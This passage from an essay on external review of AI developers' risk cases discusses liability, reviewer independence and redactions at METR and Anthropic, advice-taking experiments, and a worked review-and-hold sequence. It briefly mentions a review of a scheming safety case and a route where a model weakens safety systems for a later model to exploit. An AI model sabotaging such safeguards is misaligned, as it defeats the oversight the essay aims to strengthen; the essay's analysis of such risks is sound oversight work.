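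Shared blame can also make a developer take more risk. In the earlier example, a developer that cared only about money stood to gain $1 billion from a release and could lose at most $10 billion in a catastrophe, so it would release its model at any risk below 10%. If courts treated a reviewer's approval as a partial excuse and cut the developer's loss to $5 billion, the developer would release at any risk below 20%, although the release is worthwhile for society only below 3%. This is true whether the reviewer asked questions or made its own estimate.

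How much responsibility shifts from the developer to a reviewer depends partly on the law. Legislators could make a developer fully liable for harm even when a reviewer had approved the release, which would preserve the developer's financial reason to look for problems. The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for some harms to third parties, so legislators would need to decide whether a regulator's approval counts as a defense. Full liability would be harder to justify if the regulator had ordered the developer to use a particular safeguard and that safeguard caused the harm. If a regulator wrongly blocks a safe model, only the regulator can answer for the lost benefits.

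Heavier liability could also make developers less candid. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with disclosing mistakes in August 2026, some of them alarming, that it could have kept to itself. If every such admission became evidence in a lawsuit, the company's lawyers would probably want fewer of them in the next report. One remedy would be to punish developers more for hiding a problem than for reporting it.

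### Who appoints and pays the reviewer

A reviewer that can embarrass or stop a company should have to answer for its own work, and whether it does depends partly on who chose it. Anthropic invited METR to do its reviews. Mowshowitz thinks the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust should use its power to request an outside review for the next Risk Report. Even then, the Trust could reject a weak reviewer, but it apparently couldn't appoint a tough one that Anthropic hadn't proposed.

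METR's income comes mainly from donations. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier developers. It does use a significant amount of free access to their models. It also has a small contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI, and the UK's AI Security Institute is among its funders. If a government body had to decide between METR's estimate and a developer's, the developer could point to METR's government ties, just as METR's critics can point to the free access.

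Access may influence a reviewer more than money does. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. But 春夏冬 reports that the six METR staff who now work inside Anthropic use its hardware and office space. They couldn't do this work without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture. Outsiders would want to know what other business a consulting company does, or hopes to do, with a developer it evaluates.

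METR has been open about this pressure. It wrote that its 2026 pilot study of four companies "was not designed to provide robust accountability". To maintain good relationships with the companies, it objected only to the redactions that bothered it most and tried not to invite comparisons of their safety or capabilities, so readers would have learned little about which of the four was the least safe. One reader commented beneath the report that the relationship matters more to an evaluator than the evaluation does to the company.

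The record since then is more reassuring. METR publicly criticized Anthropic's evidence in May 2026, and Anthropic gave it greater access in October. So at least one company has not punished a critical reviewer, although METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion before and after. A better test would come if METR told a developer that a model was too dangerous to release.

A reviewer can also become involved in the case it reviews. Before METR's formal review of the 2025 sabotage report began, a few of its staff had commented on earlier drafts as individuals. Early comments probably improve a report, and research on accountability favors an early start. But a reviewer who helped shape an argument may find it harder to call it bad later. METR disclosed the comments, so readers can take them into account.

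### Whether outsiders can check the reviewer

Outsiders can judge a reviewer only by what it is free to publish. METR's terms have varied from one review to the next.

| Review | The developer's power over the text | What readers could learn |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Anthropic's sabotage report | Anthropic read the review before publication, on the informal understanding that it would only check for leaks | METR said that Anthropic had changed nothing |
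| March 2026, sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic could veto publication | METR could say that a review was under way, so readers might have noticed a veto |
| May 2026, internal AI agents at four companies | No company could veto the report, but each could leave the study in secret or redact its own confidential information | METR mentioned redactions only if it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions |
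| October 2026, misalignment section of Anthropic's August report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review | METR said that Anthropic had removed nothing |
| November 2026, research speed at Anthropic | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | METR could say that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the hidden material |

A veto may influence a review even if the company never uses it, because the reviewer knows the company could block a harsh draft. A right to redact confidential facts is safer if the reviewer can tell readers about the redactions, as METR could in November.

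A developer can also keep evidence from readers without redacting anything. In 2025, Anthropic asked METR to judge its redactions, including whether they struck a reasonable balance with the public's interest in transparency. Anthropic's February 2026 report contained no redactions, but it relied heavily on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey, and gave only summaries of the results. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out the underlying material. Readers can see where a paragraph has been blacked out, but they may not notice that a summary is incomplete. A reviewer's terms should therefore cover omitted evidence as well as redactions.

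Reviewers can make some of their reasoning easier to check. METR (2026) included an appendix on how its two reviews of the Opus 4.6 report differed. Readers can see which objections METR dropped. They can also judge whether the changes justified dropping them, unless the developer resolved those objections in private.

If the evidence must stay confidential, a second reviewer with the same access could check the first one's work. The PCAOB does something similar for financial auditors by inspecting their audits and publishing common failings. AI reviewers appear to have no equivalent. Anthropic's use of several evaluators could help, but only if two of them examine the same question and neither sees the other's answer first.

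## Combining an independent judgment with questioning

A reviewer can question a developer's risk case and also form its own judgment, as METR did when it examined how much Anthropic's research was speeding up. When a reviewer does both, the order matters, because once it has read that the developer puts the risk at 2%, it can no longer know what it would have concluded without that number. The same is true of a developer that has heard the reviewer's estimate of 10%.

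### Whether to form a view before seeing another's

Sniezek and Buckley (1995) compared people who formed a view before seeing advice with people who saw the advice first. Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015) examined the same question in five studies in *Pushing away from representative advice*. The Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice* describes two experiments in which people guessed the age of someone in a photograph. In one, half of the 605 participants saw advice before the photograph, while the other half guessed first and could then revise.

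The advice was good because it was the median guess of a separate group, but participants thought it came from one other person. People who saw it first trusted it less and tended to settle on a number somewhat above or below it. Rader and colleagues found that these people were also more likely to look for further cues. People who had guessed first used the advice to check their own number, following it if it was close and tending to ignore it if it was far away.

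In the other experiment, with 1,232 people, some of the advice was deliberately bad, such as an age of 20 or 60 for a man of 40. People who saw the bad numbers before guessing stayed too close to them. Those who guessed before seeing any advice were more accurate overall, though both groups did better than people who got no advice.

*Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* (Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, 2012) seems to have found the opposite. Participants estimated the calories in various foods and received a small payment for each answer close to the truth. Some knew which food they were judging, while others saw only a letter in place of its name and had to rely on five or six other people's estimates.

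| Average error, in calories | Knew the food | Did not know the food |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (67 people) | 76.2 | 66.0 |
| Study 2 (89 people) | 76.0 | 66.1 |
| Study 3 (92 people) | 78.2 | 63.9, then 66.2 after learning the name |

People who didn't know the food's name made more accurate estimates but were less confident in them. In the first study, those who knew the name wrote down an estimate before seeing other people's, and they kept it unchanged 52.5% of the time. In the second study, nobody wrote down a first estimate, but knowing the name still made people worse at using other people's estimates. So a reviewer who has read the developer's case can't become neutral again just by not writing down a number.

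The two sets of results may differ because people's own information was more useful in the photograph experiments. A single guess about calories was off by 91 on average. The average of five guesses was off by 58.8, and a sixth reduced this only to 55.2, so people lost very little by leaving out their own. In the photograph experiments, people had one piece of advice, which might be bad, but they could check it against the photograph. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel say that suspending judgment matters less when the decision-maker knows more than the advisors. The experiments also differed in other ways, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

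A developer knows how it trained its model, and a reviewer may have tested similar models from other companies. Because each knows things the other doesn't, both should write down an estimate before seeing the other's. An official who knows little about the model but has to decide between estimates of 2% and 10% is more like the students who saw only a letter, and may do best to weigh them without adding a guess. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel mention a panel of physicians who drew up guidelines for gallbladder surgery. The panel's administrator could not give an opinion and only combined the physicians' views with an averaging formula.

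### Keeping the developer's conclusion from the reviewer

People often reveal their own answer when they ask for advice. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024), in *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice*, found that people did this 20% to 50% of the time when asking about quantities, partly to make a good impression. In five studies with 6,981 people, those who revealed their answer gained less from averaging it with the advice, because the advisor then shared some of their errors. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *What's Accessible Is Expressible*, argue that people are more likely to reveal their answer if they think the question through first. A developer that properly works out its 2% estimate before the review may therefore be more likely to mention it.

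In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers map the routes to harm themselves and compare the result with the developer's analysis. Ideally, reviewers would also judge how much risk remains and which parts of the case are weakest before they read the developer's view on either. Barrett and colleagues suggest that each reviewer first do this alone, so that reviewers don't influence one another too early.

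The team didn't fully follow this advice, since all six members read Google DeepMind's case before they mapped any routes. They still found routes that the case did not cover, such as a model weakening the company's safety systems and leaving a later model to exploit the damage.

They also looked for accidents that contradicted Google DeepMind's claim that an AI model would need the stealth of a top human to cause severe harm. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million within 45 minutes after installing faulty code. Neither accident required stealth. The CrowdStrike crash is the better counterexample because its losses were estimated at $2 billion or more in the UK alone, while Knight's loss fell short of the team's own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

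A reviewer can't work out how a system could cause harm without knowing what the system is, so the developer could send its material in two batches. The first would describe the model, its tools and its users, and include the raw test results. The second would contain the developer's argument and conclusion. The reviewer would open it only after making its own estimate of the risk. The separation would be imperfect, because a developer's choice of tests reveals something about what it expects to find.

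Barrett and colleagues also recommend that the organization, rather than named employees, be the author of a safety case. The organization takes responsibility for releasing the model, and criticism is easier to give and receive when it isn't aimed at a person. A reviewer that finds a route to harm that the case omits should therefore explain it and leave the developer to write the new part. If the reviewer wrote that part, it would be reviewing its own work the next time, and the developer might never learn to do the analysis.

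### Sending a decision back or refusing permission

A reviewer can have power over a decision without making it, as US courts do with government agencies. In 1981, the federal road safety agency revoked a rule that would have required carmakers to fit new cars with airbags or automatic seatbelts. Carmakers had planned to use the belts in about 99% of cars, and the agency thought too many people would detach them.

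In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), Justice White wrote for the Supreme Court that a court may not substitute its judgment for an agency's. But even if the agency was right about automatic seatbelts, it had never considered requiring airbags instead, which it still regarded as effective. The Court refused to supply the missing reasons or accept ones that lawyers had come up with afterward, and it sent the decision back for the agency to reconsider. It also said that an agency can't justify a decision by reciting "substantial uncertainty" and has to explain the evidence it does have. Many AI risk cases would benefit from the same requirement.

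The agency may change only its reasons. In *Securities Comm'n v. Chenery Corp* (1943), the Supreme Court rejected an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets. The Commission had stopped the managers of a utility company from profiting on shares they had bought during its reorganization, but the legal principles it cited didn't support the order. The Commission reconsidered and reached the same result, this time with better reasons drawn from its own experience and the relevant law. The Court upheld the new order in 1947. An AI developer could likewise respond to a rejected risk case by writing a better defense of its 2% estimate, which improves the case if the estimate is right but otherwise wastes everyone's time.

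Stack (2007) points out in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that an appeals court may uphold a lower court's judgment even if the lower court gave the wrong reasons, but may uphold an agency's action only on the agency's own grounds. METR acted more like an appeals court reviewing a lower court when it accepted Anthropic's conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 because of evidence that was missing from the company's report. Under the rule for agencies, METR would have returned the report for Anthropic to make the argument itself. This would have taken longer, but the company would have ended up with a case it could defend.

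The power to send back bad reasoning doesn't stop a well-argued mistake. Bolinder (2026) argues that courts should leave even an unwise decision alone if the agency has reasonably explained it. A reviewer's own opinion can also affect what it accepts as an explanation. All nine justices in the seatbelt case agreed that the agency should have considered airbags, but four thought it had explained its doubts about detachable belts well enough.

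A safety regulator can go further and refuse permission until the operator's case is adequate, as in UK nuclear licensing. The operator still has to make the argument, and because it bears the cost of delay, it has a reason to answer questions quickly. But a regulator that judges only the operator's argument could still grant permission based on a persuasive case that the risk is 2%, even if its own estimate is 10%. To prevent this, the regulator has to give its own estimate some weight in the decision.

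### A worked sequence

The following sequence is based on the evidence on advice, accountability and review, but nobody has tested it as a whole, and the numbers are invented. It assumes that the developer has known since the start of training that it would have to explain its reasoning to an outsider. It also assumes that the two sides have agreed on the harm, the period and the version of the model, and that they will apply the 5% threshold to best estimates.

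1. **Separate estimates.** The developer sends its first batch of material. Each side estimates the risk from each route to harm and gives its figures to a third party, who reveals them only after receiving both.
2. **Exchange of reasons.** The developer hands over its full case, and each side explains its figures.
3. **Questions on the largest gap.** The totals are 2% and 10%, and theft of the model accounts for six of the eight points between them. The reviewer asks how the developer protects the model, and the developer asks why the reviewer expects a thief to succeed.
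4. **Revision.** The developer realizes that it left theft out and adds 1.5 points. Its security records persuade the reviewer to halve its own figure for theft. Smaller corrections on sabotage bring the two sides closer there too.
5. **Published disagreement.** Both sides publish their final estimates, 4% and 6.5%, and explain why they still differ.
6. **Hold.** The reviewer's estimate is still above 5%, so the developer has to wait.

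| Route to harm | Developer, first | Reviewer, first | Developer, revised | Reviewer, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by a customer | 1.0% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Sabotage by the model | 1.0% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Theft of the model | Left out | 6.0% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| Total | 2.0% | 10.0% | 4.0% | 6.5% |

(Adding the routes is a fair approximation if two of them seldom happen in the same period.)

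During the hold, the developer improves its security. The reviewer lowers its figure for theft to 1.2%, which brings its total to 4.7%, and the developer may release the model. The developer's own total falls to 3.1%. The developer never had to adopt the reviewer's figure, but the reviewer's judgment settled the decision while the hold lasted, so this last step is a temporary form of overriding.

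If the two sides had averaged their first estimates, they would have got 6%, and the developer would have had to act without learning that it had overlooked theft. The developer also could not avoid the hold by raising its own estimate to 4.9%, because the hold depends on the reviewer's estimate.

Some steps have much better support than others. The experiments favor separate estimates, although participants were estimating ages and calories rather than AI risk. METR's reviews provide a few documented examples of questions that led to revision. The case for the hold rests mainly on an argument about the developer's incentives rather than on experiments.

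### Time, defensiveness and false alarms

The sequence could take too long. A single round of review took Barrett and colleagues three months and about four person-months of work. Google DeepMind expected its case to cover the model's immediate successors for about four months, so a review of that length would take up most of that period. Six people working full time could in principle do the same work in about three weeks, but Barrett and colleagues leave open whether a faster review is possible.

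An early start would probably save more time than a larger team would. Most routes to harm will be the same for a new model as for the last one, so the reviewer can map them before training ends. On the first day, the reviewer can also return a case that lacks a basic description of the system. Questions about test results have to wait for the finished model, when the time spent on them will conflict with the launch schedule.

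The objection that a veto would make developers defensive is harder to answer. A developer that could lose months of sales over a candid answer has a reason to send its lawyers to the meeting. The developer in the example was happy to share its security records because they helped its case. If they had shown three recent break-ins, sharing them would have raised the reviewer's estimate and prolonged the hold. Anthropic corrected its account of training pressure for a reviewer who could not stop anything, and we don't know whether it would have looked as hard if the reviewer had held a veto.

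The reviewer could reduce this problem by assuming the worst about any important question the developer doesn't answer, so that silence hurts the developer's case more than most honest answers would. That might not be enough, since a company can answer every question truthfully and still avoid looking for problems. If a veto did make developers much less candid, the hold could leave reviewers worse informed than questioning alone would.

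False alarms are the remaining worry. Suppose 10 of every 100 models exceed the threshold, and the reviewer holds 80% of those and mistakenly holds 20% of the others. It would hold 26 models, 18 of which are safe enough to release. Most holds would be mistakes, even though the reviewer is right about 80 of the 100 models.

A mistaken hold can still be worthwhile. In the worked example, the better security reduced the risk by 1.8 percentage points on the reviewer's figures and 0.9 on the developer's. Even if the developer's figures were right, the hold was worthwhile if the harm would be at least 111 times as bad as the delay and the security work combined. A catastrophe that kills thousands of people would probably be that bad. But if the developer had nothing useful to fix, the hold would cause a delay and bring no benefit.

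One safeguard is to let a hold expire after, say, 60 days unless a second reviewer, who hasn't seen the first one's estimate, also puts the risk above 5%. If the second reviewer is equally accurate and makes independent mistakes, the number of safe models on hold after 60 days falls from 18 to about 4. The number of dangerous models on hold also falls, from 8 to about 6, so more dangerous models would reach the public. Both changes would be smaller if the two reviewers relied on the same data from the developer.
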